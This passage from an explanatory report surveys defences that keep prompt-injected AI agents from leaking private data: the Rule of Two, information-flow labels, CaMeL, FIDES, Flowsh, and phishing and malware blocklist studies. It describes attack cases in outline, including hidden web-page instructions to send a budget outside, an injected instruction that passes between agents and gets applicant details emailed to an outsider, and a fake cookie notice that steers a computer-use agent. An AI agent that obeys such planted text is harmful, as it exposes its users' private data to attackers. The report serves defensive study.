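Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must supply another reliable check.

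Nadia's firm could apply the rule to her email assistant in two practical ways. It could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, which works until somebody takes over a trusted sender's account. Or it could remove C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients unless Nadia checks the draft. That second option is itself a short allowlist, so the Rule of Two still uses lists of destinations, but only for agents that have both other properties. (Removing B would mean taking away her mailbox.)

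An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might research suppliers on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the firm's files.

### How labels stop a request

Unlike the Rule of Two, which is based on what an agent could do, information-flow control is based on what the agent has actually read. It labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

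Suppose Nadia keeps a purchasing budget that only she and her colleague Omar may read. She asks her assistant whether a new supplier's prices fit the budget. The supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to send the budget to an outside site. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result. In symbols, where *i* is trusted or untrusted and *R* is the set of permitted readers:

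(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *i*₁ and *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

A common policy allows a request to recipients *D* if *i* is trusted or if every member of *D* is in *R*.

| What the assistant has read | Trusted? | Permitted readers | Request to an outside site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's instruction | Yes | Everyone | Allowed |
| Instruction and web page | No | Everyone | Allowed: it contains nothing private |
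| Instruction and budget | Yes | Nadia and Omar | Allowed: no outsider could have prompted it |
| Instruction, web page and budget | No | Nadia and Omar | Refused |

In the last row, the policy blocks the request whether it goes to the stranger's new domain, a Google form or a highly reputable site, because none of them is a permitted reader. A message to Omar would still go through. The exception in the third row lets Nadia deliberately send the budget to a new accountant. A firm that also worries about the model's own mistakes can remove that exception, but it will then have more requests to approve.

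In the earlier example of 100 attempted leaks, 40 went to reputable services. The label check would refuse those as well as the other 60. If it covered 90% of the traffic, it would stop 90 leaks, compared with 81 for the strict allowlist and 27 for the blocklist. This assumes that every label is correct.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Labels alone are imprecise, because anything in a model's context can influence its output. Once Nadia's assistant has read one hostile page, all its later actions count as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on a two-model pattern that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

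CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind, where Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
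2. The program runs and stores the results of its tool calls in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model that has no access to privileged tools.
4. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the inputs came from and whether a security policy permits the call.

Suppose Nadia asks the assistant to email Omar a summary of this week's invoices. The program fetches the invoices, has the quarantined model summarise them and emails the summary. A hostile invoice can't make the assistant open the stranger's web address, because the program contains no such step. CaMeL's main guarantee, known as control-flow integrity, is that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new action. The invoice could still distort the summary. If the program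 took the recipient's address from the invoice, only the policy check in step 4 could stop the email from going to the wrong person.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design as a break from two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. However, Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks.

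CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents call one another. They planted a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details. The first two agents followed their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary, with the hostile instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to an outsider.

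The failed assumption was that whoever gives an agent its instructions can be trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the flaw by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. These tests used no data policies, so the figures reflect only the protection from fixing the plan in advance. The repair made agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

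Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to write plans for screens it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that these plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The researchers' version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Attackers couldn't add actions, but they could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down an existing branch to a malicious site. The design had wrongly assumed that the quarantined model would describe the screen accurately. Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks against the page's underlying code and a second model, but they regard any such defence as probabilistic.

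### FIDES: hidden data that the agent may open

A plan written in advance can't handle a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the steps depend on what is on the list. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) instead lets the planning model choose one action at a time. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive. The planner may open the variable, but its context then takes on the more restrictive label, which rules out some later actions.

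The planner can often get the information it needs without reading the variable's contents. For example, it can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer on whether an email requests a meeting. The answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to convey new instructions, so a policy may reasonably let the planner act on it.

If the labels and policies are right, FIDES guarantees that private data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The guarantee doesn't cover indirect clues, so an attacker who can observe the order or timing of an agent's tool calls might still infer something about the data.

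Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, mainly with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly, and ran each with and without policy checks.

| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
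| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspecting them by hand. The policy checks therefore provided the full protection, and hiding data restored some of the usefulness lost to the checks. FIDES completed eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, and the gap grew to 16 points with OpenAI's stronger o1 model.

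The zero should be read with caution because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work, but a firm labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

### Successors and deployments in 2026

The same Microsoft group followed FIDES with Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions the checks would block. Kolluri and colleagues found that, with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

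*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) extends label checks to agents that use a browser and reports that no attacks succeeded in a test environment of 28 linked websites. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, on May 20. Microsoft has also described how to add information-flow control to systems based on GitHub Copilot's command-line agent.

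Flowsh, a command shell that tracks labels, is the most useful comparison for outbound traffic. Like Claude Code's sandbox, it sends each command's network traffic through a proxy. But it also records which files the command opens, and the proxy checks the combined label before forwarding a request. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so an agent can't remove a restriction by saving private data and sending it later.

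Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh to a sandbox that combined Claude Code's network allowlist with protection for important files. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks against a worst-case attacker, who controlled everything the model wrote after it read the hostile text.

| Defence | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
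|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Allowlist sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

This is weaker evidence against allowlists than it first appears, because the three attacks that beat the allowlist sandbox overwrote a settings file and didn't send data out. Every attack designed to steal data tried to send it to the attacker's own server, which the allowlist blocked. Kim and colleagues therefore didn't test leaks through an approved service, where label checks should have their biggest advantage. The allowlist sandbox also completed more tasks than Flowsh when nobody was available to approve requests. When a person could approve exceptions, Flowsh did better and interrupted that person far less often.

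### Three objections

Critics say restrictive labels spread until an agent can do very little. Costa and colleagues' test supports this, since policy checks halved the share of tasks the basic agent completed. Flowsh can also restrict more than it needs to, because it treats a file as read as soon as a command opens it and gives everything the command produces the same label.

FIDES and Prudentia show that hiding data and planning around the policies both help. More precise tracking would help further, but it takes more computing, and tasks already take 17 to 34% longer in Flowsh than in an unrestricted sandbox. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, calls for lighter tracking and principled rules for relaxing labels. Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of relabeling a document as trusted once a prompt-injection detector clears it, but they warn against relying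 too heavily on such detectors, because an attacker who fools the detector also gets past the label check.

The second objection is that somebody has to supply the labels and write the policies. Software can infer some labels, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Others require the kind of domain list that this approach was supposed to replace. In their tests, Kim and colleagues marked public package repositories as trusted and most other sites as untrusted. If an attacker published a malicious package in one of those repositories, Flowsh would treat it as trusted too. Flowsh also gives all of GitHub a single label, although GitHub hosts material from millions of people. Willison adds that designs like CaMeL are for developers and don't help users who connect tools from different sources themselves.

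The objection I find hardest to answer is that many useful tasks need private data, untrusted content and an outward channel together. Nine of Kim and colleagues' 17 tasks combined untrusted and private data. Without approvals, Flowsh completed only 22.2% of runs on those nine tasks, compared with 100% on the other eight. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this trade-off and deliberately design agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks.

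The usual response is to require a person's approval only when a task needs a forbidden combination. With approvals, Flowsh completed 77.8% of the runs of those nine tasks. Prudentia can also prompt the user to approve a piece of data once. If an email lists ten jobs for the assistant, Nadia can approve the email instead of each job. But if she misses an instruction hidden in the email, she approves that too.

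Kim and colleagues assumed an approver who rejected every attack. Real users approve most of the prompts they see, so they would probably miss some attacks. Fewer prompts may help. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh.

Some agents also work in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta recognises that these agents will be hard to fit into the Rule of Two and is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them. A supervising model would also make mistakes, so an attacker who can keep trying could again find one to exploit.

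## How much phishing do blocklists catch, and how soon?

A blocklist can stop Nadia's assistant from sending her bank figures to the stranger only if the stranger's domain is on the list before the assistant contacts it. The best evidence on how often lists are that fast comes from phishing, in which attackers set up a fake page, often a copy of a bank's login page, and send people links to it. Researchers have measured phishing blocklists for years, sometimes with test pages when they knew exactly when the pages went online.

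Most of these studies cover the blocklists that web browsers use. The largest list is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use. Unlike protective DNS, these lists can block one page without blocking the rest of the site. They protect an agent only if it uses a browser that checks them or its developer adds the same check.

### From a report to a warning

A phishing page usually goes through four steps before browsers warn people about it:

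1. Somebody reports the address to the company that runs the list. The report may come from a user, from the business that the page imitates or from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects and shares phishing addresses.
2. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically, fetches the page.
3. The company's systems decide whether the page is phishing. They have to be careful, because a wrong verdict would block a legitimate business.
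4. The company adds the address to its list, and browsers either download the update or query the list directly.

Chrome can also start this process without a human report. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes how, based on the browser's source code. Small models on the user's device score each page. If a score is too high, Chrome warns the user and sends the address to Google, whose verdict can then protect other users.

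Many pages get stuck at the second step because of cloaking, where a site shows harmless content or an error message to any visitor that looks like a crawler. The company then judges the harmless version, while victims still see the fake login page.

### Test pages with a known starting time

In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) built their own phishing pages to measure listing delay accurately. With PayPal's permission, they launched 2,862 harmless copies of its login page in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. They reported most of the pages to Google, the APWG and several other organisations at once, then checked the main browsers' blocklists at least every ten minutes for a week.

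Google listed 92.9% of the plainest phishing pages, in an average of 56 minutes. Microsoft's SmartScreen listed 93.2% but took roughly three to four hours (the paper gives two different averages), and Opera listed only 60.5%. Chrome on phones blocked 57.8%, although it uses the same Google service as desktop Chrome.

The results changed a great deal with the type of page and the way the researchers reported it:

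| Test pages | Listed by Google within a week (desktop) | Typical delay after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pages, reported to many organisations | 92.9% | 56 minutes |
| Lightly cloaked pages behind a redirecting link | 84.3 to 88.9% | Just under 3 hours |
| Simple pages, reported only to the APWG | 98.1% | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Simple pages, reported only to PayPal | 16.2% | 1 hour 6 minutes |
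| Cloaked pages, reported to Google as a bare address | 20.4% | 38 minutes |
| Cloaked pages, reported to Google with a screenshot and other evidence | 90.7% | 10 hours 13 minutes |

The last two rows suggest that screenshot evidence can largely overcome cloaking, because it shows Google what the crawler failed to see. But most of those pages took about ten hours or more to reach the list. Harder forms of cloaking evaded the lists almost completely. In an experiment with 378 pages, most of which used newer techniques, 299 never appeared on any of the three lists.

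Coverage also depended on organisations other than Google. Google's coverage of plain pages fell to 64.8% in September 2019, but was between 98.1% and 100% in the other five rounds. Oest and colleagues attributed much of the drop to a fault in PayPal's crawling system, which PayPal later fixed.

PhishTime also followed 4,393 live phishing addresses that imitated PayPal before building its test pages. The researchers reported any addresses the blocklists had missed, and only 183, or about 4%, were still unlisted more than two hours after being reported. This is the most favourable figure for blocklists in any of these studies. However, every address came from a feed of known phishing or from an email that somebody had already reported to PayPal, so the figure only covers phishing that had already been discovered.

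Pourmohamad and colleagues tested whether Google lists phishing pages that nobody reports. They built 735 test pages over three years and visited them with Chrome. In May 2020, Google listed 310 of the 315 pages they reported and only one of the 175 they didn't report. They told Google about the problem in February 2021, and by April 2023 Chrome's own detection had improved. Google then listed none of the plain, unreported login pages in the first 30 minutes, but it listed 10% within an hour and 51% within a week.

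The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of page. Google listed only four of 70 cloaked pages and none of the 70 pages without a login form. The second result is a bad sign for blocking leaks from agents, because an address that only collects data doesn't need a login form or even a visible page.

### How many victims arrive before the warning

A blocklist that takes nine hours to add a phishing site can help against an attack that lasts a month, but not one that is over in a morning. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company to measure both the delay and the length of real attacks. Phishing sites often load images and other files from the company they imitate. Each time a victim opened such a page, the company's servers received a request that identified the page.

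Over the year to September 2019, the company recorded 4.8 million visits to phishing pages from people it recognised as customers. The paper's summary gives this as the number of victims, but the detailed figures are for visits, and one person could make several. Of the customers who visited, at least 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

The average attack went like this:

| Hours after the first victim | Event |
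|---|---|
| 0 | The first victim opens the page |
| About 9 | The address first appears in a phishing feed |
| About 16 | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| About 21 | The last victim opens the page |

Suppose that an attack lasts *L* hours, detection comes *D* hours after the first victim, and victims arrive at an even rate. The share who arrive after detection is then 1 − *D*/*L*. With *D* = 9 and *L* = 21, that is 57%. In fact, only 37.73% of the recorded visits came after detection. (The paper also says that 62.73% came before it, so one of the two figures must be slightly wrong.)

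Victims therefore seem to arrive early, which makes sense because attackers send their emails in large bursts. But the company's servers recorded only people who reached the phishing page, not those who turned back at a browser warning or whose spam filter removed the email. For every 100 recorded visits, about 62 came in the first nine hours. At the same rate, the next 12 hours would have brought another 83, but the servers recorded only 38. The shortfall of 45 is probably partly due to warnings and filters and partly due to fewer people trying to visit.

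This also means that the 37.73% is the share of visits that got through after somebody had detected the attack, not the share that blocklists stopped.

Browser warnings were effective once they appeared. Oest and colleagues estimate that the warnings cut the attacks' success to 72% of its earlier level within an hour of detection, 44% within two hours and less than 10% from the seventh hour onwards. The main weakness was the nine hours before detection, when no blocklist could have stopped the attacks.

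Individual attacks can differ greatly from the average. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of visits by known customers. When the researchers grouped the attacks by domain, the biggest campaign lasted 259 days, while another in the top 20 drew 49,627 visits in one day. A nine-hour delay would matter little in the 259-day campaign, but it could have exposed a large share of the other campaign's victims.

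Even the long campaigns were hard to block. When the researchers reported addresses from the largest ones, the attackers had often moved to a new page or subdomain by the time the blocklists added those addresses. Blocking the whole domain would have covered the new addresses too, but eight of the 20 largest campaigns ran on hacked legitimate websites, which would also have been blocked.

### Delays measured from registration

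Delays look far longer in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), a study of 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. The paper classes 66.1% of these domains as registered by attackers for phishing and the rest as compromised, meaning legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. The median time from registration to listing was 16.3 days for the attacker-registered domains and 86 days for the compromised ones.

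These figures measure time from registration, so victims may have been exposed for less than 16 days. An attacker can buy a domain and leave it idle for months. The PhishTime researchers registered their own test domains six months before each experiment so that the domains wouldn't look suspiciously new. Measured from registration, the listing delay for their plain pages would be about 180 days, though Google typically listed those pages within an hour of the report.

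For domains that attackers registered themselves, the time from registration to blocklisting is best read as an upper limit on the time from first use to blocklisting, since nobody can use a domain before it exists. In some cases that limit is low. Half of the domains that imitated the US Postal Service were on a blocklist within 1.4 days of registration.

The 86-day figure is even less useful for judging how fast lists work, because the owner of a hacked site registered it for ordinary business, perhaps years before the attack. The classification may also be unreliable. Lim and colleagues treated every domain as compromised unless it showed signs of malicious registration, such as a brand name, a misspelled brand or a random-looking name, so an attacker's domain made of ordinary words could easily end up in the wrong group. The median age of less than three months suggests that this happened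 often, since established websites are usually older.

The domains stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average after being listed. Lim and colleagues describe them as accessible during that time, but the hosting company may have removed the phishing page much sooner. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, counts an attack as over when the domain name stops working or goes on hold, and reports that this typically happens within a day of listing. Both figures could be right, because a few domains that survive for months can raise the average far above the typical case.

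Lim and colleagues also found long gaps between lists, with the median domain reaching phishunt.io 930.8 days after it reached the APWG's list. Much of this gap may come from how they collected the data. Their APWG records begin on July 15, 2021, but their records for the other lists begin on May 31, 2024. If both lists added a domain on the first date and phishunt.io still carried it on the second, it could appear to have reached phishunt.io 1,051 days late.

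The shorter gaps are more believable. Four other lists had median delays of 2.3 to 4.4 days after the APWG. Even the shortest of these is longer than the average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset*, which lasted 21 hours, so it matters which list an organisation uses.

### Ten-minute sites and real-time checks

By contrast, Google (2024) said in March of that year that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* makes the stronger claim that they last less than ten minutes on average. The first claim is easier to believe, because even a small number of sites that survive for weeks would raise the average well above ten minutes.

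Google's claim and the 21-hour figure can both be true. Google counted unsafe sites of every kind, including any that almost nobody visited, whereas *Sunrise to Sunset* covers attacks that reached one company's customers. If a few long-lasting attacks account for most victims, the typical site can still be very short-lived.

The table applies the earlier formula to three attack lengths. The longest, 13.55 days, is the average campaign length in *Sunrise to Sunset* when attacks are grouped by domain.

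| Length of attack | Visits after listing, if listing takes 5 minutes | If it takes 1 hour | If it takes 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 hours | 99.6% | 95% | 57% |
| 13.55 days | Nearly 100% | 99.7% | 97% |

Until 2024, Chrome by default checked addresses against a copy of the list on the user's device and refreshed that copy every 30 to 60 minutes. Even if Google had listed a site that lasted ten minutes the moment it appeared, the chance that a given user's copy updated before the site vanished would have been one in three with a 30-minute refresh and one in six with an hourly refresh.

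Chrome now checks the list on Google's server instead of the copy on the device, so new entries take effect immediately. Google expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to 9to5Google. If the server repeatedly fails to respond, Chrome temporarily goes back to the copy on the device.

Real-time checking shortens only the last of the four steps, distribution. Somebody still has to find the page, and Google still has to decide whether it's unsafe. In Chrome's default mode, the real-time check flags only sites Google has already confirmed as unsafe, although models on the user's device can still warn about others. The optional Enhanced protection mode sends Google more data and uses machine learning to judge sites Google hasn't yet confirmed.

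### Newly found sites in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of coverage range from about 16% to 80%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. The highest comes from *PhishLumos* (2025), which describes a system that starts from one phishing address and searches for the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 new addresses, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. This test is generous because a firm normally relies on one list or a handful, and a flag that arrives after an attack can't prevent it.

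One of the lowest estimates is from the company Norn Labs, which reported in February 2026 that Google Safe Browsing had missed 83.9% of 254 phishing sites when Norn found them. Norn has a rival product, so it has a reason to publicise Google's failures. The sample is also small, although chance alone would probably move the result by no more than about five percentage points. The choice of sites is a bigger concern, because Norn could only test sites that its own methods found.

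A much larger test has since produced almost the same main figure. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites and ran it for four weeks in October 2026 on domains with new security certificates. They confirmed by hand that 4,042 of the flagged sites were scams. They then opened each of these in Chrome with Enhanced protection and in three other products, and kept checking for seven days.

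| Protection | All sites, at discovery | All sites, within 7 days | Password-stealing sites, at discovery | Other scams, at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Enhanced protection | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | Not given | 61.2% | 17.4% |

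Chrome's 16.3% is very close to the 16.1% that Norn's result implies, but the samples differ. Only 934 of the 4,042 sites were phishing in the narrow sense of stealing login details such as passwords. The others included fake shops, fraudulent loans and false job offers. Chrome caught 44.1% of the 934 phishing sites, a much higher share than Norn's result suggests.

Using several lists caught more phishing than using one. At least one of the four products flagged 61.2% of the password-stealing sites, compared with 49.9% for Norton, the best single product.

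The figures at discovery could understate how well the lists work in practice. Kaur and colleagues looked for sites soon after the sites obtained a certificate, so they may have found some before the attackers had sent out any links. A list that adds such a site an hour later could still protect every intended victim. The seven-day figures, by contrast, are probably somewhat higher than they would have been without the study, because the researchers immediately reported every site to all four companies. Google confirmed that these reports had helped it identify 83 of the sites.

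Chrome's 33.0% after a week is still surprisingly low, given that Google had listed 92.9% of the plain PhishTime pages in about an hour. Fake shops and job offers are harder to recognise than a copied login page, which explains part of the gap. The PhishTime pages were also unusually easy to catch because they imitated a famous brand and the researchers could report them through a Google channel that wasn't yet open to the public.

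The fairest comparison is with the 374 sites in the 2026 test that impersonated banks or credit card companies. Chrome flagged 44.1% of these at discovery and 69.8% within a week, with a median delay of 29.5 hours. The average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted 21 hours.

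## Malware blocklists, dead entries and the turnover of attackers' domains

Malware is a closer match for Nadia's compromised assistant than a phishing page, which needs a person to open it and type something in. Malware contacts its owner's server by itself, without the user noticing. This server, called a command-and-control server, sends the malware instructions and often receives what it steals, so a blocklist that includes the server's domain in time can stop a theft much like the one from Nadia's mailbox.

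### What 19 malware lists contained

In the baseline study, *Paint it Black* (2014), Kührer, Rossow and Holz examined 15 public malware blocklists and four run by antivirus companies. To build an independent reference collection, they ran more than 300,000 malware samples in a sandbox and recorded where the samples connected. They then extracted 1,689 domains from the traffic of 13 well-known malware families and checked which were on the lists.

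| Malware family | Domains | Any of 15 public lists | Any of 4 antivirus lists | Bitdefender alone | McAfee alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel | 225 | 89.3% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 79.1% |
| ZeuS | 47 | 53.2% | 95.7% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| Gamarue | 127 | 18.9% | 86.6% | 62.2% | 47.2% |
| Sality | 417 | 1.2% | 82.3% | 73.4% | 27.3% |
| Gbot | 321 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| All 13 families (calculated) | 1,689 | 25% | 90% | 65% | 63% |

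For eight of the 13 families, the public lists together held less than 20% of the domains. They did well only for families that had a specialised list. The 89.3% figure for Citadel overstates the lists' value, because one of the specialised lists came from Microsoft's 2013 action against Citadel. About 70% of the domains on that list already led to sinkholes, which are servers that security organisations use to take over malicious traffic. Without Citadel, the public lists' overall share falls to about 16%.

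The antivirus lists did much better, but the 90% figure is for all four combined. Bitdefender and McAfee each listed about two-thirds of the domains. Browserdefender, the weakest of the four, listed none for most malware families.

These percentages also don't account for timing, since a domain counted as covered however late the public lists added it. Of the domains that Abuse.ch's specialist trackers eventually listed, 80.2% were on the list within a week of the sandbox first recording them. For UrlBlacklist, a general list, 53.5% of the domains it eventually listed were added more than a month after the sandbox first recorded them. The true delays may be longer, since attackers could have used a domain before the sandbox recorded it.

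Public lists of control servers held about 54% of the domains of the three families that Abuse.ch tracked. If 80.2% of these were listed within a week of the first sighting, the lists had only about 44% of the families' domains by then. Kührer and colleagues did not measure delays for the antivirus lists, so nobody can adjust the 90% figure for them.

### Entries that outlive their domains

Many entries on the public lists were dead. Kührer and colleagues could classify the domains on 12 lists, and on eight of those, between 40% and 85% of the entries were unregistered, meaning nobody owned the domain at the time. The largest list, UrlBlacklist, had 127,745 domains. It had dropped only 281 entries in more than two years, and 72.3% of those that remained were unregistered.

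A dead entry does little harm to security. An agent can't reach a server through a name that no longer exists, and the entry will block the name again if an attacker registers it again. But dead entries make a list's size a poor guide to its value. Without the unregistered names, UrlBlacklist would have had only about 35,000 domains. Old entries can also block a legitimate site if a new owner takes over the name.

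Entries on more recent lists can be dead within hours of being added. In 2020, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers, published a free blocklist. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) visited 250 of its domains within four hours of their listing and found 71% unavailable. Some sites may have been online but hidden from the researchers, who used one browser in one country. However, another defence had acted against 58.4% of the list's 46,832 domains before the coalition added them.

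The coalition's checks explain much of the delay. It automatically listed a domain only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of security products, had flagged it as malicious. This kept mistakes rare, with only three of the 250 sites looking legitimate. But by the time ten products recognise a domain, it is no longer new. Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's main sharing group reached the list.

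The list was more useful against new kinds of abuse. Among domains with pandemic-related names, other defences had acted first on only 25.1%. Domains that collect data from AI agents are also a new kind of abuse, so a list that included them could add a lot to other defences. But a rule that requires ten existing scanners to agree would probably keep most of them off.

### Feeds that hardly overlap

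Many organisations also buy threat intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated collections of malicious domains, network addresses and file fingerprints. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) reported significant limitations in both public and commercial feeds. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared feeds from two market leaders. Vendors of this class charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

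Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 4.0% of the domains linked to a group appeared in both feeds. When both feeds listed the same item, one listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this comparison covered only 44 items. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. These users worried less about missed threats than about false alarms, which waste analysts' time, so vendors may have little commercial reason to improve coverage.

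Free lists differ just as much. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) tested three of them in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, using a week of traffic from a research and education network. The traffic contained more than 890 million DNS responses and 1.79 million distinct names.

| List | Names matched | Also matched by HaGeZi's list |
|---|---|---|
| Open Threat Exchange (phishing and scams) | 27 | 3 |
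| HaGeZi's Threat Intelligence Feed | 2,907 | – |
| Université Toulouse Capitole (malware) | 236 | 27 |

The Open Threat Exchange and Toulouse lists had no matches in common. Together, all three lists matched 3,140 of the 1.79 million names, or about 0.18%. This percentage doesn't measure coverage, because nobody knows how many of the names were malicious.

Low overlap suggests low coverage for the same reason that ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. If few of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was a small part of the population. Suppose that lists A and B each contain a random selection of the same malicious domains. Then:

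Estimated coverage of A = (domains on both lists) ÷ (domains on B)

On the topics that both paid feeds covered, the larger feed contained 13.0% of the smaller one's items, and the smaller feed contained 1.3% of the larger one's. These percentages would therefore be the formula's estimates of each feed's coverage.

However, real lists aren't random selections from one population. A complete list of phishing domains and a complete list of malware domains might have no entries in common, even though each covers its own subject perfectly. Plonka and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between the free lists to curators' different views of what counts as a threat, with one curator blocking a popular domain that another deliberately allows.

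High overlap doesn't prove high coverage either, because one list may have copied another. The public resolver Quad9 appears to have imported the coalition's list in May 2020, after which the two overlapped heavily, although Quad9 had found none of those domains itself.

The comparison of 22 attacker groups is harder to explain away, because both vendors were tracking the same groups. If every entry was correct and each vendor aimed to list all of a group's domains, an overlap of 4.0% means their coverage rates could add up to at most 104% on average, so they could not both have covered much more than half of the domains. Actual coverage could be far lower, or the vendors may have chosen to track different parts of each group's activity.

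Public feeds still had large gaps in 2026. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes an AI system that collected signs of attacks from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for 31 days, then looked for related domains and files. PhishTank, a public phishing feed, lacked 95.4% of the phishing domains and addresses the system found. Across six public feeds, the missing share ranged from 83.0% to 99.6%.

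False alarms by the system don't seem to explain why the feeds lacked most of what it reported. Two security engineers checked 500 reports that matched nothing in the six feeds and judged 1.8% to be false alarms, compared with 2.2% of 500 reports that did match. But the feeds were usually faster on the items they shared with the system, which was first only 18.7% of the time.

### Two-dollar domains

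Blocklists go out of date quickly because attackers can replace domains cheaply. In *INFERMAL*'s sample of 14,474 domains that attackers had registered for phishing, nearly half cost $2 or less. At $2 per domain, an attacker could use a different one for each of 100 firms for $200. Attackers often buy domains in bulk. *INFERMAL* cites a 2013 study in which 80% of spam domains were registered in groups.

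The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 2.30 million maliciously registered phishing domains in the year to April 2026, up from 1.19 million the year before. The center counted another 914,576 in the next three months, or about 10,000 a day. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, because the number of phishing reports the center collected also nearly doubled.

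*INFERMAL* also examined what attracts attackers to particular registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Its main model estimated how the number of malicious domains varied with each registrar's prices and practices:

| Feature | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
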